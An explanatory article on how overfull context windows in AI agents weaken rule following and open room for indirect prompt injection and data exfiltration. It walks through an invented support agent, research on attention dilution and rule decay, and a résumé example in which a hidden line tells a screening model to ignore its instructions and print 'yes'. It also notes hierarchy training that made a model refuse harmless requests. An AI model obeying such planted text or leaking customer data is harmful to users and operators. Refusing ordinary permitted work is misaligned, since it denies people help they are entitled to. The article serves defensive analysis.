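# How overfull context windows affect instruction following, prompt injection and data leaks in AI agents

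## What fills an agent's context window and who can write to it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as a search engine, a code editor or a ticketing system, which it uses over many steps to carry out a task. At each step, the model can draw only on its training and its context window, the text it can read at that step. Agents fill this window quickly. An agent investigating a software fault may read thousands of log lines, dozens of source files and several web pages, and the same window also holds the operator's rules for the agent. If the window holds too much, the model may follow those rules less reliably, attackers could have more places to plant instructions, and the model could have more private data to leak.

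### The loop that fills the window

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token is about four characters for Gemini models, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words.

A model on its own can only write text. The harness makes it an agent by running its tools and controlling what goes into the context. This software starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, and the tool definitions, which describe each tool and its inputs. It adds the user's request and sends everything to the model. If the reply contains a tool request, such as one to open a file, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the context and sends the whole context to the model again. This repeats until the model writes an answer without requesting another tool.

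Text stays in an agent's context unless something removes it. According to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, earlier turns are kept in full, and the system prompt, tool definitions, messages and tool results all count toward the limit. A log excerpt that the agent opened at step 3 is therefore still in the context at step 30, even if it wasn't useful. The harness can shorten the context through compaction, which replaces older parts with a summary. It can also limit what enters the context through retrieval, in which software searches a larger collection and loads only the passages that seem relevant to the task.

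Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with illustrative token counts. Before the user types anything, the context already holds 7,850 tokens, including 4,200 for the system prompt. The user then sends a 45-token request to fix a login bug. To find the bug, the agent reads four files (6,900 tokens) and searches the code (600), and it later runs the tests (1,200). These steps add 8,700 tokens of tool output, more than everything loaded at the start and nearly 200 times the length of the request. The user sees almost none of this output, because the terminal shows only one line for each file the agent reads. A person watching the session could not easily notice a strange sentence in the middle of a file.

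### How large the windows are

Earlier generative models could process only 8,000 tokens at a time, according to Google's *Long context*. Many Gemini models now accept a million or more, which Google equates with 50,000 lines of code or eight average-length English novels. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists a window of up to 1 million tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the same figure for a model released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

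The size of the context window depends on the product as well as the model. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists Claude Opus 4.8 with 500,000 tokens in the chat application and 1 million in Claude Code, while some older models are limited to 200,000. Pricing discourages developers from using long prompts only in some cases. OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-6 Astra once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, whereas Anthropic charges its standard rate for long requests to its million-token models.

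Google suggests using the large context window to supply all the relevant information at the start, but on the same page it recommends leaving out tokens that the model does not need. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. A context can therefore be overfull long before it reaches its limit if it contains text that the task does not need.

### One sequence, with labels

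The interfaces through which programs call these models keep the system prompt, the user's request and a fetched web page apart, as messages of different types. The types vary by company. Anthropic's interface, for example, puts tool results in specially marked blocks inside user messages, while OpenAI's gives them their own type. In each case the harness assigns the label. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software then turns the messages into a single sequence of tokens, in which special marker tokens show where each type begins. The model sees the label but has no independent way to check where the text came from.

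Labels help only if the model has learned to treat differently labelled text differently. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposes that system messages take precedence over user messages, and user messages over text from third parties, including tool output. The model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that are consistent with higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales chatbot should speak Spanish if the user asks, but it should disregard or refuse a request to ignore the operator's instructions and sell a car for one dollar.

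The team taught this to GPT-3.5 Turbo with two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to respond as it would have to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without the lower-ranked text. They treated every instruction in web pages and other tool output as conflicting. Resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, and the model also resisted kinds of attack absent from the training examples. However, the training also made it sometimes ignore or refuse harmless requests.

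Wallace and colleagues compare their ranking to the privilege levels of an operating system. The comparison describes the goal well but overstates how firmly the ranking is enforced. In a computer, the processor blocks an ordinary program from privileged operations whatever the program's code contains. A language model learns the ranking in training, and the same network that reads the attacker's text also has to apply the ranking. No separate component stops the model from acting on a sentence in a web page. The developers' rules also allow some looseness. As He and colleagues note, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, gives tool output no authority to instruct by default, while Anthropic explicitly describes its ranking for Claude as non-strict.

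A rule against obeying any instructions in files would not work for coding agents, because some files exist to instruct them. Many repositories contain a file called AGENTS.md, with directions for any agent that works on the code. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* cautions that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in such files, and strongly recommends that developers audit the files their model can reach. A model that is better at following instructions may also be more likely to follow those written by someone who should not be directing it.

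### Indirect prompt injection

Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably weigh instructions by their source, because everything ends up "glued together into a sequence of tokens". Willison, a programmer, coined the term prompt injection for attacks that exploit this weakness. An injection is direct when the person using the application types it. It is indirect when it is in content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and aims to make the agent act against its user or operator. An indirect attack requires access only to something the agent will read.

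*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines prompt injection formally. An application joins an instruction *s* and some data *x* end to end, written *s* ⊕ *x*, and passes the result to a model *f*, which returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*). The attacker cannot change *s*, but can replace *x* with a doctored version *x̃* that contains a task of the attacker's choosing. The attack succeeds if the model carries out that task instead of the one the user intended.

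The paper's running example is a program that screens job applicants. The instruction is to check whether a candidate has at least three years' experience with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and the data is the text of a résumé. A candidate without the experience adds a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and print "yes". The candidate can hide the line from human readers by using white text on a white background, which text-extraction software still picks up.

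This definition makes it possible to measure an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The word "instead" in the definition is too strict for agents, because an agent can forward a user's emails to a stranger and still answer the user's question correctly. That run counts as a successful attack, but a user who checks only the answer will not notice it. Each rate applies only to the model, attack texts and harness tested, and it does not measure how often people attempt attacks.

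### An agent holding 150,000 tokens

In an invented example, an engineer at a software company asks an engineering-support agent why some customers' payments have failed since the last release. The agent reads the customers' tickets, pulls logs from the payment servers, opens the relevant code in the repository and looks up an error message on the web. Its context now holds 150,000 tokens, or roughly 90,000 to 120,000 words of ordinary English. Its system prompt contains the company's rules, including that the agent must not send customer data outside the company and must record every change in the ticket.

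| Part of the context | Tokens | Share | Can an outsider write to it? | Does it hold private data? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| System prompt | 1,500 | 1.0% | No | Possibly: internal rules |
| Tool definitions | 10,000 | 6.7% | Only if an outside supplier provides the tool | Little |
| Tickets | 8,000 | 5.3% | Yes | Yes: customer details |
| Logs | 40,000 | 26.7% | In part: lines that record user input | Yes: account and session data |
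| Repository files | 50,000 | 33.3% | In part: code from outside contributors | Yes: unpublished code, sometimes passwords |
| Web pages | 15,000 | 10.0% | Yes | No |
| Earlier conversation | 25,500 | 17.0% | Not directly, though it may quote outside text | Yes |

The system prompt makes up 1% of the total, down from 13% when the agent started with only the system prompt and tool definitions loaded. The rules have stayed the same while the text around them has grown. Only experiments can show whether that affects the model. The agent has used about 15% of its million-token window, but the same text would fill three quarters of a 200,000-token one.

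Untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the operator or user could have written, is easy to recognise in a ticket or a web page but harder to recognise in a log. A web server typically records the address each visitor requested and the browser name sent with the request, and a login system may record the username someone typed. These fields are all free text, so a stranger without an account can put a sentence into any of them, and it will sit among thousands of lines that the company's own machines produced. Code can also contain untrusted text if a project accepts changes from outside or includes other people's libraries. A tool definition is untrusted too if another company supplies the tool. Willison points out that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, encourages users to mix tools from different sources.

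Outsiders can write freely to tickets and web pages, which take up 23,000 tokens. They can also write parts of the logs and repository files, which bring the total to 113,000 tokens, or three quarters of the context. Nearly all of that text will usually be harmless, but an attack may need only a sentence or two. The tickets, logs, repository files and earlier conversation, which together make up 82% of the context, all contain some private data. Because tickets, logs and repository files can contain both private data and text written by outsiders, an operator cannot simply separate the agent's dangerous sources from its confidential ones.

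### Three questions about adding more

Suppose the harness adds another 40,000 tokens of logs from an internal system that no outsider can reach. Attackers gain nothing, but the rules become an even smaller part of what the model reads. Researchers can use entirely harmless text to test whether the model still obeys the rules.

Suppose instead that the agent opens one more ticket, 100 tokens long, in which an attacker has hidden an instruction. The context is barely longer than before, so any harm comes from what the ticket says. This raises the questions of whether reading more outside text lets in more hostile text, and whether hostile text works better or worse when surrounded by a lot of other material. Reading more could expose the agent to more attacks but make each one less likely to work, since an agent with a long context might overlook the attacker's instruction as easily as the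 operator's.

Finally, the agent might load 500 customer records when the engineer's question concerned only one. Even if the agent still follows its rules and no attacker is present, the window now holds data about 499 more people. That data can leak if the agent has a way to send it outside and a mistake or an injected instruction leads it to do so. Exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone who should not have it, is a particular danger when one agent has private data, untrusted content and an outgoing channel.

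## How length and position affect what a model uses

An agent's system prompt stays in the context at every step, so its rules are always available to the model. Whether those rules influence what the model writes next depends largely on attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text each time it produces a token.

### How attention divides its weight

Inside the model, each token is a vector, or list of numbers, which the model updates layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head copies information from earlier tokens into the current one. To do so, the head computes a query vector *q* for the current token, which encodes roughly what information would be useful at that point. It also computes two vectors for every token so far: a key *k*ᵢ, which describes what the token has to offer, and a value *v*ᵢ, which is the information itself.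 The match between query and key gives a score, *s*ᵢ = *q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*, where *d* is the length of the vectors. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

*w*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ)

Finally, the head adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. The weights always sum to one. For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding a fourth token with a score of 0 lowers the first token's weight to 61%. Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so even useless text slightly lowers the weight of every other token.

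In the invented support agent from the previous section, the system prompt has *m* = 1,500 tokens. Suppose that, as the agent decides whether to send an email, one head gives every rule token a score of *s* and each of the *N* other tokens a score of 0. Since e⁰ = 1, the rules' share of the weight is

*m*·e^*s* / (*m*·e^*s* + *N*)

With *s* = 3, each rule token gets about 20 times the weight of a token outside the rules. Suppose the agent has read little beyond the tickets and its context holds 20,000 tokens. *N* is then 18,500, and the rules get 62% of the weight. At 150,000 tokens, *N* is 148,500 and the rules' share falls to 17%, although neither the rules nor their scores have changed. To bring the share back to 62%, *s* would have to rise by ln(148,500 / 18,500), or about 2.1.

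| Tokens in the context | Rules' share if *s* = 3 | Score needed for a 62% share |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20,000 | 62% | 3.0 |
| 150,000 | 17% | 5.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3% | 7.0 |

The share falls quickly, but the score needed to restore it grows only with the logarithm of the length. Fifty times as much text requires about four extra points. This is a toy model of one attention head, and trained models can learn sharper scores that keep the relevant text dominant. They also have many heads, and a small weight may be enough if the information it carries is distinctive. So we can use this arithmetic to see why length could matter, but not to estimate how much it does.

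Sharper scores help less if some of the other text resembles the operator's rules. Suppose 5,000 of the other tokens come from a contributors' guide in the repository and a customer's security policy pasted into a ticket, and the head scores them the same as the operator's 1,500 tokens of rules. However high that score is, the operator's rules can get at most 1,500 / 6,500 of the weight, or 23%. To give them more, the head would have to learn to tell them apart from the similar text, which is harder than learning to ignore log lines.

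### Lost in the middle

The best-known early evidence on position is *Lost in the Middle* (2024), in which Nelson Liu and colleagues tested models that are now obsolete. They gave each model a question someone had typed into Google and a set of Wikipedia passages. One passage contained the answer, and a search system had picked the others because they looked relevant. The team moved the answer passage to different places in the list.

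Given 20 passages, or about 4,000 tokens, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the answer was in the first passage, 53.8% when it was in the tenth and 63.2% when it was in the last. Accuracy plotted against the answer's position forms a U. With no passages, the model answered 56.1% correctly from memory, slightly more than when the answer was in the tenth passage.

The model scored 88.3% when given only the answer passage. Adding 19 other passages lowered its score by more than 12 points even with the answer in the best position, and moving the answer to the middle lowered it by another 22. The 20-passage context was about as long as the system prompt in Anthropic's simulated Claude Code session.

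### Context rot

In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three researchers work at Chroma, which makes a retrieval database and so has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of long contexts, but they released their code so that others could repeat the tests.

The Chroma team started from a standard test called needle in a haystack, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long document and asks the model about it. Leading models had reached nearly perfect scores on the usual version, where the question and the needle share most of their words. The team kept each question and needle fixed, checked that nothing else in the document answered the question, and varied only the amount of surrounding text. They used eight lengths and 11 needle positions.

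Performance fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the passage containing the answer shared less of the question's wording. The models could usually answer these harder questions when the document was short, so the difficulty of the questions alone doesn't explain the drop. Someone asking an agent why payments failed is in the harder situation, because they don't know how the cause is worded in the log.

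The team also added distractors, sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question. In one test, the needle gave the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. One distractor gave a professor's advice, and another gave the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew with input length. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while the GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer.

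Distractors correspond to the lookalike text in the toy model, and agents collect a lot of them. A payment log may contain hundreds of lines that differ only in account number and time. An agent that opens a configuration file, edits it and opens it again has both versions in its context, though only the second is current.

Even text unrelated to the question affected the results in ways that are hard to predict. All 18 models did better when Hong and colleagues shuffled the document's sentences than when the document was coherent. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a stray sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay, and they offer no explanation.

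Accuracy in their needle test was about the same at all 11 positions, with no U-shaped curve. In a talk summarised in hamel.dev's *P6* (2025), Hong cautioned that putting important information at the start or end may not be a reliable remedy. Position did matter in another test, where models had to copy up to 10,000 repetitions of a word with one different word among them. The models were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came near the beginning. Whether position matters therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

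Chroma's most realistic test used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Each model answered them once with the full history, averaging about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, averaging about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Letting the models reason before answering improved both scores, but the scores with the full history remained lower. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history didn't give the dates of two events, although it did.

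The full histories are longer than the extracts, but they also contain distractors, and the model has to find the relevant parts before it can use them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that length itself made the results worse, though a developer might care only that the short version works better.

### Length without the search

Du, Tian and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). They gave five models mathematics, question-answering and coding problems with varying amounts of padding, and looked at cases where the models could retrieve the relevant text perfectly. Performance still fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, at lengths well within the models' advertised windows.

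Performance fell even when the padding was only whitespace, and even when the padding was masked so that the models could attend only to the relevant tokens. Dilution cannot explain the result with masking, because softmax then divides the weight among the relevant tokens alone. The distance between evidence and question cannot fully explain the drop either, since performance also fell when the evidence came immediately before the question. Something about working far into a long sequence seems to hurt these models even when there is nothing to search for or ignore. Having the model copy out the evidence before solving the problem recovered some of the loss.

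*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) reports padding experiments that are closer to an agent's situation. The researchers used AgentHarm, a benchmark in which a model carries out harmful or harmless multi-step tasks with simulated tools, such as a search engine. They chose its easiest versions, which include step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, and added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding.

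With 200,000 random tokens after the task description, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast, which advertised a window of 2 million tokens, got much worse between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and scored zero at 200,000. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only 10 points, but its longest runs are hard to interpret because the paper lists its window as 128,000 tokens. The team stopped testing GPT-5 on harmless tasks at 10,000 tokens because its results were stable and the runs were expensive. The steepest declines came from a small model and one built for speed, so they may be weak evidence about the strongest models of the time.

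The kind of padding also affected scores. On the harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with passages of unrelated fiction, lower with encyclopedia articles on the topic, lower still with random tokens, and lowest with descriptions of other tasks, which could pass for the model's own instructions. These scores also reflect how often the model refused, so they measure ability less cleanly than the scores on harmless tasks do.

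For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, padding placed after the task description did more harm than padding placed before it. In a working agent, nearly all the added text comes after the instructions, so a harness that only appends tool output produces the more harmful arrangement by default. A developer could instead repeat the request near the end of the context.

### Why position matters

Researchers have proposed several causes of position bias, including the causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Earlier tokens can therefore influence more of the context. This imbalance grows with each layer, because later tokens absorb information from early ones and pass it on. In a model with two layers, information from token 1 can reach token 100 by 100 routes, one through each token from 1 to 100, but information from token 99 can reach it by only two. Wu,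 Wang and colleagues show mathematically in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) that this favours the beginning of the text.

Position encoding can have the opposite effect and favour recent text. Models need it because a query and a key would otherwise match equally well wherever their tokens were. Many models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. This tends to lower the scores of distant tokens. Wu and colleagues describe a trade-off between this decay and the accumulated advantage of early tokens. If both effects are strong, tokens in the middle benefit least, which would fit the U-shaped curve.

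Training data adds to the problem, because models see few examples of text that depends on something far back. A training sequence of *L* tokens contains *L* − *d* pairs of tokens that are *d* positions apart, so three quarters of all pairs are less than *L*/2 apart and only about 1% are more than 0.9*L* apart. Chenxin An and colleagues found in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) that open models could typically make effective use of no more than half the length they were trained on, which they attribute to this imbalance. Much of the training text is also shorter than the maximum, which makes long distances even rarer.

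Hadeliya and colleagues suggest two causes for their results. When padding follows the task, the instructions are very far back, and that pattern was uncommon in the model's training. They did not test this explanation directly.

Developers can alter the size of the effect by training on longer documents, changing the encoding or teaching a model to look things up across a long context, which may be why Chroma found no U-shaped curve in newer models. An operator's rules come first, which the causal mask favours, but they are also the text furthest from the agent's next action.

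### Scores in late 2026

Models have improved a great deal since these experiments. OpenAI reports results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on the MRCR test. The model is given a long conversation in which the user makes several nearly identical requests, and it must reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third. In the version with eight of these replies, called needles, the other seven are distractors. Anthropic has used GraphWalks, which fills the context with a network of nodes with random-looking names. In its breadth-first-search task, the model starts at one node and follows the links outwards. Agentpedia, a website that covers AI models, gives the GraphWalks results for Claude Mythos 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8.

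| Test | Model | Score at the shorter length | Score at the longer length |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MRCR v2, eight needles | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| MRCR v2, eight needles | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |

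The GraphWalks scores are F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both missing nodes and wrongly included ones, so they cannot be compared with the MRCR percentages.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score drops by almost 18 points between the two MRCR lengths, while GPT-6 Astra's drops by fewer than four. Willison said that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems of long contexts. That seems fair for finding a passage among very similar ones. But OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so a developer who uses less reasoning effort may get a lower score.

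The GraphWalks scores still fall with length, but the task also gets harder because a longer context contains a larger network. Hong and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to separate the two effects. Comparing GraphWalks tasks at a single length is more informative. At 1 million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 when asked only for the nodes that link directly to a given node, and 79.4 when it had to follow chains of links. Since the model can look up direct links almost perfectly, most of the remaining difficulty seems to lie in combining facts from different parts of a long context.

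Practical coding work may be a better guide to agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes ProgramBench, a test in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, compared with 85.4% for Claude Opus 5, and some of its runs filled the whole million-token window. This is strong evidence that a model can do useful work in a very long context. But the score is an average over runs of many lengths, so it cannot show whether the agent made more mistakes late in a run than it would have with a shorter history.

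The U-shaped curve has faded more than any other older finding. It was already absent from Chroma's needle tests in 2025, and a model that scores 96% or more on MRCR at up to a million tokens cannot have a large blind spot in the middle. Distractors also do less harm than they did, at least for the best models and for distractors like those in MRCR. Longer inputs still hurt performance when the answer depends on several connected facts. The experiments with whitespace and padding used models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of those effects in the latest models is uncertain. Many agents also run on smaller and cheaper models, and the older results may describe those models better.

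### Why finding a fact is different from obeying a rule

All the lookup tests end with a question, which indicates that something earlier in the text matters and usually describes it well. In terms of attention, the question produces a query that matches the right keys. A model gets no such cue when it needs to apply a rule. When the support agent is about to email a log file to an outside contractor, nobody asks it what the system prompt said about customer data. It has to connect the rule with the action unaided, while everything it has just read is about the failed payments. It might therefore send the file even if it could repeat the rule perfectly when asked.

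A rule that requires an action is harder to test in this way than one that forbids an action. To follow a rule to record every change in the ticket, the agent has to notice when an entry is missing, and no text in the context indicates that it is. Hong and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a benchmark in which models must identify what has been removed from a document. Performance on it also declines with length, even though the models are told to look for a gap.

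A lookup test also scores a single answer, while a rule applies at every step. If its lapses were independent, an agent that complied 99% of the time at each of 30 steps would finish the task without a violation only 74% of the time, even though a 99% score on a lookup test would look close to perfect.

Finally, a model can find a rule and still not follow it. The user may press for a quick answer, a file may contain instructions that conflict with the operator's, or the rule may make the task harder to finish. Needle tests contain no such conflict, because the model has no reason to withhold the sentence it found. A test of whether a model becomes less likely to follow rules must give it repeated opportunities to break one.

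## How instructions lose force as the context grows

The support agent has one prohibition, never to send customer data outside the company, and one requirement, to record every change in the ticket. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) argues that models stop following prohibitions as a session goes on but keep following requirements. If that is right, the agent could still be recording every change in the ticket after it had started emailing customer data outside the company.

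### A debugging session with eight rules

Gamage ran 4,416 trials with 12 models. In each trial, the model helps an engineering team find out why a web application's connection to its cache timed out. It can read files, run commands and search logs, using tools that return invented data. A turn consists of one message from the user and the model's response. The user describes the fault at turn 1, and at turn 2 tells the model to read a file called security_policy.txt and acknowledge its rules. The user then makes a few specific requests, and after that only asks the model to continue investigating. Finally, at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asks for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checks whether the summary obeys eight rules.

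Three of the rules are requirements: begin with "STATUS:", include the incident number and end with an audit tag. The five prohibitions rule out bullet points, Markdown headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

The experiment has three arms. In the first, the model has only its three basic tools. In the second, the harness adds 20 definitions of cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, for the turns leading up to the summary. In the third, it instead adds 20 definitions of monitoring tools that are similar in length and structure but unrelated to cloud operations or security. Most combinations of model, arm and turn had 30 trials.

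Mistral Large 3 gave the most striking results. The table shows the percentage of its summaries that followed each rule. Only the second column describes sessions with added tools.

| Turn of the summary | No bullet points | No bullet points (20 cloud tools added) | No code blocks | No first person | Incident number | Audit tag |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 73 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
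| 10 | 53 | 53 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 13 | 37 | 37 | 73 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| 16 | 33 | 43 | 77 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| 20 | 27 | 33 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| 25 | 20 | 20 | 53 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

Compliance with the bullet-point rule fell by 40 percentage points between turn 5 and turn 16. Every summary contained the incident number and opened with "STATUS:", but compliance with the audit tag requirement dipped to 93% at turn 16, although the paper's abstract reports 100% compliance for the requirements.

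The pattern was less clear in the other models. Without added tools, Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60% at turn 5 to 10% at turn 25, but it also left the audit tag off most of its summaries at every depth. Nemotron 120B's compliance fell from 77% at turn 5 to 43% at turn 10, then moved between 43% and 63%. It met the requirements least often early on, including the incident number in only 37% of its summaries at turn 5, against 100% at turn 25. Gemma 4 31B used bullet points in two of 363 trials and otherwise followed every rule, and Gamage doesn't know why.

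Gamage recorded per-rule results for only these four models. For the other eight, the paper gives the share of summaries that broke at least one rule of either kind. GPT-4o-mini broke a rule in every summary at every depth, so its results can't show a decline in compliance. Without added tools, Claude Sonnet 4's share rose from 16% at turn 5 to 27% at turn 25, while GPT-4.1's moved between 3% and 33% with no clear trend. The claim that prohibitions lose force but requirements don't is therefore based on three models, not 12.

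### Length or content

Gamage attributes the decline to dilution, the shrinking share of attention in the previous section's toy model, but some of the results don't fit this explanation well. At turn 5, adding the cloud tools' definitions raised the average context from 2,639 tokens to 12,623, and Mistral Large 3's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 73% to 50%. More conversation also lowered compliance, but from turn 10 onwards the same 10,000 tokens of tool definitions did no consistent harm, and at turn 16 the model did slightly better with them than without.

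In a regression over about 4,000 trials, however, failures rose with the number of tokens, and the number of turns did not improve the prediction once the analysis accounted for tokens. The tokens came from several sources, including tool definitions, tool output and the model's own replies, and the regression can't show which of them caused the failures.

Gamage ran a better test with the neutral tool definitions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Averaged over the six depths, the cloud tools raised the share of summaries that broke a rule from 33% to 46% for Gemini and from 19% to 27% for Llama. The neutral definitions reproduced 38% of Gemini's increase and none of Llama's. Gamage concludes that the content of the definitions explains 62% to 100% of the effect. The neutral definitions averaged 620 tokens each, compared with 482 for the cloud tools, so they should have caused more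 failures if length alone were responsible.

However, these percentages are shares of small differences. With about 180 trials per arm, Llama's seven-point gap has a standard error of about four points, so chance could have produced much of it. Gamage added this arm before adding the four models with rule-by-rule results, and never ran it on them. The experiment therefore doesn't separate length from content for Mistral, Qwen and Nemotron, which show the split between prohibitions and requirements.

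### Whether prohibitions fade faster

Of the five prohibitions, only the ban on bullet points had a large drop in compliance in all three affected models. Compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell in Mistral Large 3. The other three prohibitions evidently lasted for 25 turns. Compliance with the ban on the first person, which Gamage rated as equally hard, stayed at 93% or above in all three models without added tools, and compliance with the bans on headings and on "however" never fell below 87%.

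The rules that failed went against what models usually do. When a user asks for a clear and detailed technical summary, many models default to a bulleted list. Few incident reports need the word "however", so models can easily avoid it. On this reading, the strength of the competing habit matters more than whether the rule forbids or requires something.

Earlier replies may also contribute. Each reply that begins with "STATUS:" gives the model another example to copy, but a reply without bullet points doesn't show that they are forbidden. A reply that does use bullet points becomes an example of breaking the rule. Gamage discusses this explanation and concedes that the experiment cannot separate it from dilution.

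The scoring may exaggerate the difference too. A summary meets the incident-number requirement if the number appears once, but a single bullet anywhere breaks the prohibition. If each line has a 1% chance of being a bullet, a 50-line summary obeys the rule 61% of the time and a 100-line summary only 37%. Gamage did not adjust for length, and later summaries may be longer because they have more of an investigation to cover. If so, compliance would fall even if the model were no more likely to use a bullet on any given line.

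Mittal's *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern when it gave o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B a formatting rule and added further tasks to the same prompt. Adding five arithmetic problems reduced compliance from 86–89% to 67–72%. Compliance fell most for requirements that apply at the end of the answer. A single arithmetic problem reduced DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase by 50 points, while compliance with bans on particular words hardly changed. Mittal suggests that models keep following a prohibition because it applies to every word they write, whereas a closing phrase is needed only after hundreds of tokens of other work. The study used only six prompts for each type of rule and varied the workload rather than the length of the context, but its results still make it hard to treat requirements as more reliable than prohibitions.

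Agents can also become less reliable at following instructions as a session goes on. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instruction, placed in the CLAUDE.md file that the agent reads at the start, was to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "@tracked". Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent that initially complied 75% of the time would comply about 57% of the time after 14 more functions.

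The average hides large differences between tasks. When the agent built an analytics dashboard, compliance in one category of file fell from 98% over the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards. When it added a login system, compliance did not decline steadily. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data and had not planned to test it, so it needs replication. But it counts against the idea that an agent keeps following a requirement because it can see earlier examples of compliance, since every function with the comment was an example for the next one.

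McMillan had planned to test how the rule file affected compliance. Lengthening CLAUDE.md from 25 lines to 500 made no detectable difference (60% and 64% compliance), and neither did moving the rule within the file or contradicting it in a second file. Compliance varied much more with the task and with how much the agent had already written. Late in a long session, the support agent may be as likely to omit a ticket entry as to leak a record, and an operator who sees it follow one kind of instruction can't assume it is following the other.

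### From formatting rules to security rules

Gamage used formatting rules because a program can check them reliably. Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as a ban on revealing internal server names, since both suppress something the model would otherwise write and training reinforces neither. The claim about training is doubtful for some security rules, because Wallace and colleagues specifically trained a model to resist attempts to extract its system prompt. A model may also treat a leaked password as more serious than a stray bullet point. Gamage accepts that nobody has measured whether security rules decay as fast as formatting rules, and proposes testing this next.

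Another gap is that the abstract describes policies in system prompts, but the experiment's system prompt only told the model to help with the cache fault. All eight rules came from a file the model opened at turn 2, so they were tool output, which has the lowest rank in the instruction hierarchy. The user told the model to acknowledge the rules, which gives them some authority, but a model might still reasonably give a file's formatting policy less weight than the operator's own instructions.

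*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 open models in simulated workplaces and found that they broke a rule more often when it was part of the workplace than when the user stated it. In most of these cases, the model had read the rule and written it down first. Gamage's figures may therefore overstate how quickly models abandon rules in a real system prompt. They apply more directly to the many companies that keep their policies in files for agents to read.

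### Refusals that come from training

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so some limits on an agent's behaviour don't depend on text in the context. Hadeliya and colleagues, whose padding experiments the previous section described, also measured how often agents refused the harmful tasks in AgentHarm. As they added up to 200,000 random tokens after the task, refusal rates rose for some agents and fell for others.

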